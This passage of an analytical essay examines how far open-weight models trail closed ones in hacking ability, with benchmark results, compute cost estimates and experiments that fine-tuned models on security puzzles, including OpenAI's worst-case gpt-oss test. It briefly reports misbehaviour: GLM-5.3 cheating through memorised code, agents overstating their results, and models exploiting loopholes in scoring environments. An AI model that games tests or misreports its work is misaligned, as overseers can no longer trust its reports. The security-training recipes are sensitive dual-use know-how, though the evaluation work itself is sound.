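GLM-5.3 was about two months behind by the first row's measure and had not caught up by the other two. In the debate over Mythos Preview, the evidence of a leap was also stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them. But CyberGym may just have become too easy to separate the models, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6% on it, within a point of both.

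Models may also score higher on tests of flaw-finding because they remember the original code. The company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which can reveal the planted flaw (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Sometimes this only confirmed what the model had already found. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so it is unclear whether memory makes the lag look shorter or longer. Memory is less likely to help with CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to carry an attack through a simulated network. GLM-5.3 completed three of its 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

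### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Mythos 5

By December, however, AISI had found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 performed comparably on three new ranges. The test was fairer than most. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) notes that both models used the same software and hacking tools, and that AISI ran Mythos 5 with its safeguards off. The simplest range, a small company network called Doing Life, has antivirus software running on every machine and weaker login methods disabled.

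Martin reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the Doing Life network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version of the network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the hardest range, Zero Energy, which two newer OpenAI models had already completed.

Three successes in ten and two in ten are hard to tell apart, and both are compatible with very different abilities. The Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval, a range of true success rates that fit the result, for a share of successes p in n attempts:

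(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives a confidence interval of about 11% to 60% for its success rate. The interval for Mythos 5 is about 6% to 51%. If Mythos 5's true success rate were 40% and Kimi's were 20%, Kimi would still do at least as well about 22% of the time in ten attempts each. "Comparable" therefore means that AISI found no difference in a test that could have missed a large one. Results on the harder version of the network add a little support for Kimi. Zero Energy was too hard for either model, so it adds no support.

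Taken at face value, the result implies a lag of about four months if measured to Kimi K3.1 Pro's release in October, or about five if measured to November, when Moonshot published the weights. Anyone who wants to run the model privately has to wait for the weights. AISI concluded that the gap "has broadly held" since July.

Moonshot itself may have been closer than that. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking data from the model before release, so the public model probably understates what Moonshot could have built. The lag between public models is the right number for estimating when attackers will get an ability, but it can overstate how far apart the companies are.

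These ranges also have no human defenders, so they don't measure how well a model avoids detection when someone is looking for it. Nobody has published a comparison of open-weight and closed models on that skill. The lag against a well-defended company could be shorter than five months, or much longer if closed models are better at hiding.

### A near tie on web applications

An open-weight model came within one target of the top score in BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026), a ranking last updated on 25 November. Each model attacks 100 private practice targets, which are websites and web APIs, without source code or hints. A target counts as solved only if the model proves all four stages of an attack. Claude Opus 5 solved 22 targets. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the open-weight model, solved 21, as did Grok 4.6, a closed model from xAI.

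The open-weight model nearly tied the best closed model in BB Arena's ranking, but this doesn't show that the lag has vanished, because much stronger closed models may be missing from the ranking. BB Arena excluded 11 of the 31 configurations it tested because refusals stopped each of them on more than ten targets. The ranking includes neither a Mythos model nor GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that beat Zero Energy.

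The other models also ranked in an unexpected order. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 12 targets and GLM-5.3 only eight, although each has beaten DeepSeek's earlier models on other tests or set open-weight records. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol solved five, less than half as many as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences in running time and token use may explain some of this. GPT-6 Sol ran for about six minutes on each target, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ran for about 25. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also used 4.66 billion tokens in total, more than six times as many as Claude Opus 5, and might have ranked much lower under an equal token limit.

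BB Arena's operator also advertises practice targets of this kind as training material for AI developers. A developer that bought them could train its model on targets written by the same people who wrote the test, even if the test's own targets stayed private. There is no evidence that DeepSeek did so, but the operator has a commercial reason to make developers care about the ranking. BB Arena does support the narrower claim that at least one open-weight model performs about as well on web attacks as closed models available to paying customers, when the models don't refuse and the token limit isn't tight.

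### Whether hacking lags more than general ability

If closed models have a private advantage in security, open-weight models should be further behind on hacking than on everything else. A lag that is equally long in all subjects would point to general training instead. The natural measure is:

excess lag = lag on hacking − lag on general ability

Epoch AI has published both terms, each from an index that combines many benchmarks. Simply averaging the scores would not work, because 50% on a hard benchmark means more than 50% on an easy one, and few models have taken every test. The method Epoch AI introduced in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* instead gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores under this formula:

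expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

With a steepness of 1, a model with capability 3 should score 73% on a benchmark with difficulty 2, and 27% on one with difficulty 4. We can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests. Epoch AI's general index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and its hacking counterpart is the Cyber ECI. A single number per model cannot show that a model is good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them, as GLM-5.3 seems to be.

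*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) estimates that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on the Cyber ECI, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI had published the estimate by 23 October 2026. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average lag in general ability since January at four months. The cyber lag is two to three months longer, which looks like an advantage for closed models specific to security.

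The subtraction is shaky, though, because the four-month figure is an average over January to May, while the six-to-seven-month figure describes a single model in the autumn. The gap varies a lot over time, growing while closed models improve and dropping suddenly when a better open-weight model comes out. Epoch AI's autumn estimate came about two months after GLM-5.3, just as Moonshot was releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro.

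The estimated lag also depends on the date Epoch AI counted back from. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model scored about the same as the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Read literally, this means late March to late April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so its lag at release would have been four to five months, in line with Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, and almost none of the excess would remain. If Epoch AI was instead counting back from August, GLM-5.3 matched only the closed models of January or February, and the excess remains.

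A cleaner comparison uses one model, one tester and one date. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, but only about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from 11 December. It therefore trailed by 4.3 months on hacking and 6.1 months overall, or about two months less on hacking. A private advantage in security would instead make the lag longer on hacking. However, this result may not apply to open-weight models in general, because GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, may have focused on coding. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, a category in which it included hacking.

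The trend is also evidence against a lasting advantage in security. AISI's estimate of the lag on hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four. If the two estimates can be compared at all, the hacking lag was much longer than the general lag in 2025 but only slightly longer a year later.

Settling the matter would require computing both indices for the same models on the same day and reporting the uncertainty in the difference. Even a clear excess could have several causes, including private security data, filters on what a closed model will write, or a decision like Moonshot's to leave hacking data out. Some of the excess might not be specific to security. GLM-5.2 was 4.3 months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks and 6.7 months behind on "The Last Ones", a longer hacking test. Longer tasks require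 models to keep track of a plan for hours, which they also need to do in ordinary programming.

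## General training: compute, unpublished methods and published recipes

The lag on hacking is not clearly longer than the lag on other capabilities. This is what one would expect if hacking ability comes from general training, as Anthropic maintains. "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," Carlini and colleagues wrote in April. They credited general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they said had also made the model better at patching flaws. If they are right, outsiders would have to match a lab's whole training process, and a good security dataset would not be enough.

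### How general gains could produce a leap in hacking

The statement looks hard to reconcile with the size of the jump, which seems too large to be a gradual improvement in programming. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 1,000 open-source projects and grades the worst crash they can cause on a five-step scale, where the fifth step is full control of what the program does next. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth step on ten fully patched targets.

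But gradual improvement can look like this when a task has many steps and one mistake ruins it. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps (the numbers here are invented). A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the exploit about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). At 95% per step, it will succeed about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). That moderate gain in reliability would help just as much with ordinary programming. The example is consistent with Irregular's view that closed models led mainly because they were more reliable over long stretches.

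Mythos Preview was also a jump in general ability. Anthropic tracks its models on the AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's general index. With Mythos Preview included, the recent rate of improvement on the index was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where Anthropic split the timeline. The error bars are large, partly because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure the model. Still, a secret hacking dataset would not have raised the whole index that much.

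A developer could train a model in security skills without doing so "explicitly". General coding data contains a lot of security work: reports of memory errors, the patches that fixed them, discussions of why a patch failed, and public solutions to CTF tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in environments, which are tasks with software that scores the result. An environment that rewards a model for reproducing a crash and repairing it teaches most of what vulnerability discovery requires, although a developer could truthfully classify it as debugging. Anthropic runs thousands of these environments, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account of Kaplan's December post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

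A company that regularly measures its models' hacking ability may also come to prefer training choices that raise the score, without ever training on a hacking task. Nothing indicates that Anthropic did this. Its statement is believable, but it would be true either way, so it rules out less than it seems to.

### Seven months ahead, with a second lab close behind

Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in hacking, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which appeared within weeks, was about three months ahead by the same measure, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The two intervals overlap, so the four-month difference between the models is uncertain.

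Some people thought Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI traced this to confusion between two versions of Mythos Preview. Testers had run some benchmarks on an early checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through development), which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The April version, which Project Glasswing's partners received, was much stronger. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that the newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

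GPT-5.5 matched an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview almost at once, but not the finished model. Anthropic had put a first version into internal use on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. If both checkpoints had the same pre-training, as their shared name suggests, then something Anthropic did late in development produced the lead over GPT-5.5. That would place the advantage in post-training, the stage labs disclose least about.

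Like GPT-5.5's success on "The Last Ones", this near miss is evidence against the idea that Anthropic had a secret no other lab had. It is little evidence of what developers outside the frontier labs can do, since OpenAI has money, staff and unpublished methods on a similar scale to Anthropic's.

### A bigger model or a better method

Mythos Preview may have been ahead of the trend because Anthropic spent more on it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd points out that the model costs about five times as much to use, which suggests it is about five times larger. He notes that Anthropic had been behind on the general index and may just have caught up.

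A rough calculation shows that this could be nearly the whole story. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, and Epoch AI estimated that training becomes about sixfold more efficient each year. If the trend in ability rests on both, the effective amount of training grows by 4.3 × 6, or about 26-fold, a year. A model five times larger, trained on the same data, needs five times the compute. In months of trend, that is worth:

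12 × ln 5 / ln 26 ≈ 5.9 months

That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of seven months. The calculation tends to overstate how much spending explains, because some growth in model size was expected anyway and price is only a loose guide to size. But larger models are usually trained on more data too, which would make the increase in compute more than fivefold.

Anthropic's account suggests that its gains came at least partly from an unpublished method. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, with little help from AI. It declined to describe the advance publicly because the details were "research-sensitive", though it told outside reviewers more. This is the closest thing in the debate to a lab admitting a private advantage. But Anthropic was investigating whether AI had begun to speed up its research, and it did not estimate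 how much of the jump came from the advance and how much from a bigger model.

Anthropic's next release after Mythos Preview weakly suggests that Mythos Preview's gains came from its size rather than a new method. Anthropic placed that next release, the cheaper Claude Opus 4.7, within the error bars of the old trend. A new method that worked on any model should have improved Opus 4.7 too, though it might not have if Anthropic built Opus 4.7 on an older base.

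The case for unpublished methods became stronger later in the year. According to 机器之心's reading of Kaplan's charts, Mythos Preview had a pre-training loss of 0.250 in April, and Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 0.243 by September. Lower loss is better, and Opus 5.5 is probably the smaller model, since it comes from the smaller Opus class. OpenAI's progress also sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, so training on more code of that kind might account for part of the drop.

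Published research shows no similar acceleration. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) followed seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, including a chess program, matrix multiplication and the fast training of a small language model. None had clearly accelerated by August. This is weak evidence, because most of the seven have little to do with frontier training and the language model is tiny. Together with the labs' curves, though, it suggests that the labs' internal methods were improving faster in 2026 than published ones.

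### Less compute than outsiders thought

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Like McCandlish, he said that most of the year's Claude models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single run.

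Kaplan's rule covers only "most" models, so Mythos and the related Fable models could still have used more compute, as Vladimir Nesov observed in a reply to backslashN's *Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. In one example he supposes 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Fable 5. That number is a guess, but the models at the centre of this debate are the most likely exceptions to the rule. backslashN added that, according to a clarification by McCandlish, Kaplan's figure includes post-training, so Anthropic is not leaving a huge reinforcement learning run out of the count.

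Anthropic also has a reason to publicise how little compute it uses, since a low figure would help it argue that compute is a poor measure of capability. California and New York both define frontier models partly by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic has been calling since June for a threshold of 10²⁵. But publishing a false figure would be a foolish risk, because Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators.

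By Kaplan's account, training a frontier model takes less compute than outsiders believed. But Anthropic gets its results with that compute by using methods it has mostly not published, and an outsider who uses the same amount with older methods will get a worse model. The highest outside estimate for any model is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Our World in Data. If this estimate is right, OpenAI used more than nine times as much compute on that model as Anthropic uses on most of its models, though outsiders may have overestimated OpenAI's compute too.

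Loss figures from older models show how much a model can improve after pre-training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their AECI scores were 130, 132.9 and 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had equal losses, but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3, but scored 12 points less. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the two companies measured loss on different data and that testers ran the models under different settings, so only comparisons within one company mean much. Two developers with equally good base models can end up with very different capabilities because one is better at reinforcement learning.

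### What 10²⁶ operations cost

To estimate the cost of a training run, we assume that a modern AI chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. The chip can theoretically do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data.

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

69 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $140 million

This takes about 32,000 chips running for three months. A run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, Nesov's figure for Fable 5, would cost about $420 million.

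DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model in December 2024 to check the assumptions. Training compute is commonly estimated as 6 × the number of weights used for each token × the number of training tokens. V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million chip-hours, so each chip performed about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. DeepSeek also assumed a price of $2 per chip-hour, for a total of $5.6 million. At that speed and price, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $170 million, so the estimate of $140 million is roughly right.

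The cost of reaching the same ability then falls as methods improve. At Epoch AI's figure of a sixfold fall each year, $140 million becomes $23 million after one year. But labs keep some of those improvements private. The last column is based on the assumption that outsiders learn only enough to cut the cost by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, each year, so they need two years to match a lab's progress in one.

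| Years after the original run | Cost with all the gains | Cost with only the public gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $140 million | $140 million |
| 1 | $23 million | $57 million |
| 2 | $3.9 million | $23 million |
| 3 | $0.6 million | $9 million |

The square root is an invented figure, because nobody has measured how much of the yearly gain is public. Under that assumption, an outsider without the private methods would pay about 15 times as much after three years as one who has them, but the total of $9 million is still not a large sum for a company.

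Many organisations could pay for the original run. Its $140 million cost is more than Z.ai's 2025 revenue but about 0.2% of the company's market value in July 2026. Any sizeable state could afford it. The chips also exist outside the biggest labs. Epoch AI estimated that the five best-resourced developers had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A small skilled team could not pay $140 million, but if it had a donor and knew the methods, it might be able to pay the second-year cost of $3.9 million. One person with a downloaded model could not manage the run in any row of the table.

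Finding out what to run costs more than the run itself. Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter, nearly $10 billion by You's figure, would pay for about 70 such runs. Much of that money goes on serving customers, but Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, which he takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

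rate of progress in methods ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (compute for research)^0.45

A team with as many good researchers as a lab but 1% of its research compute would make discoveries at 0.01^0.45, or about an eighth, of the lab's rate. If it also had 1% of the researchers, the rate would be a hundredth of the lab's. The exponents are rough guesses, and the formula ignores everything a team can learn by reading, but it gives a rough estimate of the disadvantage of a team that can afford only the final run.

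### What published recipes give away

Outsiders can read a great deal about training methods. The best-known example of a valuable published method is the "Chinchilla" correction of 2022. Until then, developers followed a rule, named after the same Jared Kaplan, that led them to build models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Researchers at DeepMind published a better balance, which let every developer get more from the same compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake survived for so long partly because it made little difference until training runs became very large. A small team would have had little chance of noticing it. The same is true of the methods Davidson describes, because their benefit also grows with the size of the run.

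The same essay argues that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have probably produced less than a tenfold gain in total. Epoch AI's figure of sixfold a year compounds to 36-fold in two years. If both figures are about right, most of the progress must have come from better data, better post-training and many engineering details. Technical reports usually describe the algorithm openly but give few details about these other improvements.

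DeepSeek's report on V3 discloses a lot, including the model's structure, the training settings, the number of tokens and the chip-hours. It describes the data only in general terms, and DeepSeek notes that the $5.6 million training cost excludes earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1 describes a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model when software can confirm that its answer is correct. It also describes two approaches that failed: scoring each step of the model's reasoning, and searching through a tree of possible continuations. Developers rarely publish such failures, though knowing about them can save a reader weeks of work. But DeepSeek did not release the questions it used to train R1.

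Moonshot's July 2025 report on Kimi K2, an earlier relative of Kimi K3, has the same gap. It explains the optimiser that kept training stable over 15.5 trillion tokens, describes how Moonshot generated practice tasks that require tools, and mentions a system that could run more than 10,000 isolated test computers at once. A competent team could build a similar system from that account, but it would still have to write the tasks and scoring software, then find out which tasks teach a model something useful.

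That last part is slow. If a scoring program has a loophole, the model learns to exploit it, and Kaplan links some of the misbehaviour that Anthropic recently reported to faulty environments. A lab that has debugged thousands of environments therefore has an advantage that a paper can't easily convey. Other labs can reproduce it with money and time, since it doesn't depend on a single clever idea. Moonshot and Z.ai evidently acquired good enough environments of their own, unless they made up for weaker ones partly by training on Claude's outputs, as some people allege.

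### How far fully open models have got

Fully open models don't have these gaps, and two releases from 2025 show what public resources had achieved by then. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, released Olmo 3 in November, with 32 billion weights and about 6 trillion training tokens. A group of Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens. The rule of 6 × weights × tokens and the same assumptions about chips give these figures:

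| Model | Training compute | Approximate cost of the run | Runs of this size in 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million | 87 |
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | $9 million | 16 |

The Allen Institute reported that its reasoning version of Olmo 3 came close to the performance of Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size from Alibaba, while training on about a sixth as many tokens. This is evidence that published methods and public data can compete with a company's private data when the models are small. The evidence concerns mathematics, reasoning and general coding, and Qwen 3 was much weaker than the closed models of its time.

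Neither model comes close to testing whether public methods could produce Mythos Preview. Apertus used a sixteenth of 10²⁶ operations, which would put it about a year and a half behind at Epoch AI's rate of sixfold a year, even if its makers knew everything the labs know. A weak hacking score from a fully open model would therefore mostly reflect its limited compute. A fully open run at 10²⁶ operations would be more informative, but someone would have to be willing to spend $140 million on a model and give it away.

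### Whether AI can fill in the missing methods

Outsiders might not need the labs' papers if AI could work out the missing methods for them. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested this using Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method human researchers had recently published that trains a model to teach itself from its previous mistakes. They asked AI agents that had never seen the method to invent something that would improve a model by as much. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.

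In an earlier test with a more favorable result, one of Anthropic's outside partners gave an early version of Mythos Preview a machine learning task whose solution was unpublished. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 had found two. Recovering most of the ideas behind a known solution may be easier than devising a method that delivers the full gain, and each test used only one problem.

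So AI could not yet replace a lab's research department in the autumn of 2026, and an unpublished method still gave its owner some protection. Skilled people working with these models would presumably do better than the models alone. Owen and Bye also tried two newer models that already knew of the human method, and these did better but still did not fully solve the task. That may be the more discouraging result for a small team hoping to rebuild a frontier model from the literature, because it means the team could know about a published method and still fail to get it to work.

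## Training on security data

A small team can train an open-weight model further on security tasks, many of which are public, as a cheap alternative to a frontier lab's general training. If security data were closed models' main advantage, this would be the obvious way to catch up. In August 2025, researchers at Amazon and at OpenAI both published attempts at this, with very different results. In October 2026, Moonshot reported the reverse experiment, removing security data from a model's training and measuring how much hacking ability the model lost.

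### How a public flaw becomes a training task

Training a model on security requires tasks that software can grade automatically. Capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles work well because the model submits a hidden string that is either right or wrong. Turning real flaws into tasks takes more preparation. Public databases describe known flaws, and open-source projects publish both the faulty code and the fix. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), a study of training on such records, combined short descriptions of flaws with entries from the US National Vulnerability Database, GitHub's security advisories and related code.

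*CyberGym* (2025) is a widely used test built from the same kind of material, with 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. In its main task, a model gets a description of a flaw and the code from before the fix, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. A program then runs that input on the old and fixed versions, and the model passes if only the old version crashes. A harder setting withholds the description, so the model has to search for the flaw, and an easier one also provides the fix.

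A model can pass all of this without writing a working attack. *ExploitGym* (2026) tests whether models can write one, using 898 flaws in ordinary programs, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. Testers can switch the usual defences on or off. *CyberGym-E2E* has 920 tasks that run from finding a flaw to repairing it, and most of the work of building them was automated.

Developers can build training tasks in the same way as these three tests, which makes high scores harder to interpret. The software vulnerabilities in CyberGym are old and public, so the training data of a model trained on public bug reports probably includes some of the answers.

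Once the tasks exist, a developer runs a model on them many times and keeps a record of each attempt. There are two common ways to learn from the records. In imitation, the developer discards the failures and trains a model to reproduce the successful attempts step by step. In reinforcement learning, the model in training makes the attempts itself, and each result makes the choices behind it more or less likely in future. A common version, which DeepSeek used for its R1 model, compares each attempt with others at the same task:

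advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success therefore gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. *Antares* (2026) applied this method to small models that search a codebase to locate a flaw, so its use in security is public knowledge.

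The table shows which ingredients an outsider can easily get.

| Ingredient | Public | Costly or private |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Archives of past CTF competitions | New puzzles that no model has seen |
| Real flaws | Descriptions, old code and fixes | Flaws that nobody has disclosed |
| Solutions | Thousands of write-ups by competitors | Records of professionals at work on real systems |
| Environments to practise in | Tools that build simple ones automatically | Realistic networks, and large collections that someone has debugged |
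| Starting model | Open-weight models | The best closed models |

### Two experiments with public puzzles

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Amazon used public data almost exclusively in *Cyber-Zero*. They started from 6,188 write-ups in which competitors explain how they solved a puzzle. Most of the puzzles no longer ran anywhere, so the researchers simulated them. One copy of DeepSeek's V3 model played the competitor. Another copy, which could see the write-up, played the computer. It invented plausible responses to each command and could give a small hint when the competitor got stuck. The researchers kept 9,464 simulated attempts that ended with the right answer and trained other models to imitate them.

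*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, used real environments. An Arizona State University archive supplied 658 puzzles, and DeepSeek's model wrote the files needed to run them. Setting up one puzzle can take an expert an hour, while the automatic process took half a second on average, and 98% of the puzzles worked in three separate builds. DeepSeek V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder then solved 274 of the puzzles, sometimes with a competitor's write-up as a hint. The researchers removed the hints from the records and kept at most two successes per puzzle, which left 486 successful attempts for models to imitate.

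Both experiments trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and tested it on the same 323 puzzles, none of which were in the training set. The figures are the percentages of puzzles solved.

| Model | High-school level (91) | University level (192) | Professional level (40) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 65.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 22.0 |
| After CTF-Dojo (486 attempts) | 83.5 | 10.4 | 17.5 | 31.9 |
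| After Cyber-Zero (9,464 attempts) | 82.4 | 13.5 | 17.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 82.5 | 6.2 | 27.5 | 30.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 37.2 |

CTF-Dojo raised the model's overall score by 9.9 points, to within about five points of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model from 2024. CTF-Dojo did almost as well as Cyber-Zero with a twentieth of the data, presumably because a model learns more from a real computer's responses than from invented ones. The score rose almost linearly as the researchers added attempts, so training on more than 486 would probably have raised it further.

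The percentage gain amounts to about 32 more puzzles solved, including 16 at high-school level and only five at professional level. On the professional set, the trained model still solved fewer puzzles than DeepSeek V3, whose attempts it was trained on.

The cost of the training run was tiny. Even if every attempt had been as long as the limit of 32,768 tokens allowed, two passes over the data would need:

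6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰ weights) × (486 × 32,768 × 2 tokens) ≈ 6.1 × 10¹⁸ operations

At the speed and price assumed earlier for a frontier run, that is about four chip-hours, or $9. The equivalent for Cyber-Zero is about $170. Neither figure includes the cost of generating the attempts. The group also used older chips, and small runs use chips less efficiently, so the actual costs were probably several times higher, though still low enough for one person to pay.

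Some of what the models learned was probably not about security. Cyber-Zero also trained SWE-agent-LM, which other researchers had made by training Qwen2.5-Coder to fix software bugs. The original 7-billion-weight Qwen model solved 10.8% of the puzzles. The bug-fixing version solved none, and after Cyber-Zero's training it solved 16.7%. The bug-fixing version had probably become so used to one scaffold that it could not operate another, since learning to fix bugs is unlikely to have erased all its security knowledge. Much of the later gain therefore probably came from learning to use the new scaffold.

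By late 2026, general models had far surpassed both results. Each trained model had solved seven of the 40 professional puzzles, which make up the Cybench test. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) reports that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 solved 39. The researchers gave it an elaborate scaffold, but DeepSeek's v4 Flash had already solved most of the puzzles on a small budget. The testers added no security training to either model, though the developers may have.

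### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI had better tools than Amazon's researchers but gained less from training on security data. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, the company wanted to know how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could train the model further but could not have built it. OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 CTF puzzles with the reinforcement learning software that the company uses for its own reasoning models. The model could use a command line and browse the web, except for pages that contained solutions.

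On professional-level puzzles that the researchers had held back, the score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below that of o3, OpenAI's closed model of the time. On five small cyber ranges, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. Imitating successful attempts by a precursor of o3 didn't help, and letting the model choose the best of several next steps helped a little. Neither method added more than four percentage points. The researchers estimated that an attacker who relied on repetition would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set.

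Wallace and colleagues say this is because most of the model's failures had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, gave up on promising approaches and sometimes just guessed. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so training on 264 puzzles could add little.

This also suggests why Amazon's researchers did so much better. Qwen3-32B started with weaker habits as an agent, and a few hundred good examples could fix some of them. If so, security puzzles are useful partly as practice in working at a computer, and a model that has had that practice elsewhere gains less from them, which is consistent with both results.

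OpenAI had a motive to find little danger, because it wanted to release the model and cited the result in deciding to do so. But the researchers were open about the test's limits. The training set was small, with many cryptography puzzles and no undisclosed flaws in real software, and the scaffold was simple. The experiment is good evidence that a private training system can't make up for a weak starting model, but poor evidence about what the same system could do with a large private collection of security tasks.

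### Whether stronger models gain more

The result may not hold for the models of late 2026. Reinforcement learning works only on tasks that a model sometimes solves. If a model solves a task once in a thousand tries, it has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts (1 − 0.999¹⁶), so it rarely has a success to learn from. If it solves the task once in ten tries, the chance is 81%. In 2025, gpt-oss scored zero on OpenAI's ranges, so training on them would have been useless. Kimi K3 has since finished AISI's much longer range once, so a developer who trained it on similar ranges would have successes to reward.

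Stronger models also make fewer of the general mistakes that held gpt-oss back, so a larger share of their remaining failures may come from gaps in security knowledge. But Irregular attributes the closed models' lead in mid-2026 to reliability over long stretches, which matches OpenAI's diagnosis from a year earlier.

A model's starting score is a poor predictor of how much it will gain from training. Cyber-Zero's data raised Qwen3-32B's score by 11.4 points but the older Qwen2.5-32B's by less than five, although they started about a point apart. Among the 14-billion-parameter models, the older one gained slightly more. Repeating OpenAI's experiment on GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a public training set, would be far more informative than extrapolating from any of these results.

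### What Moonshot took out

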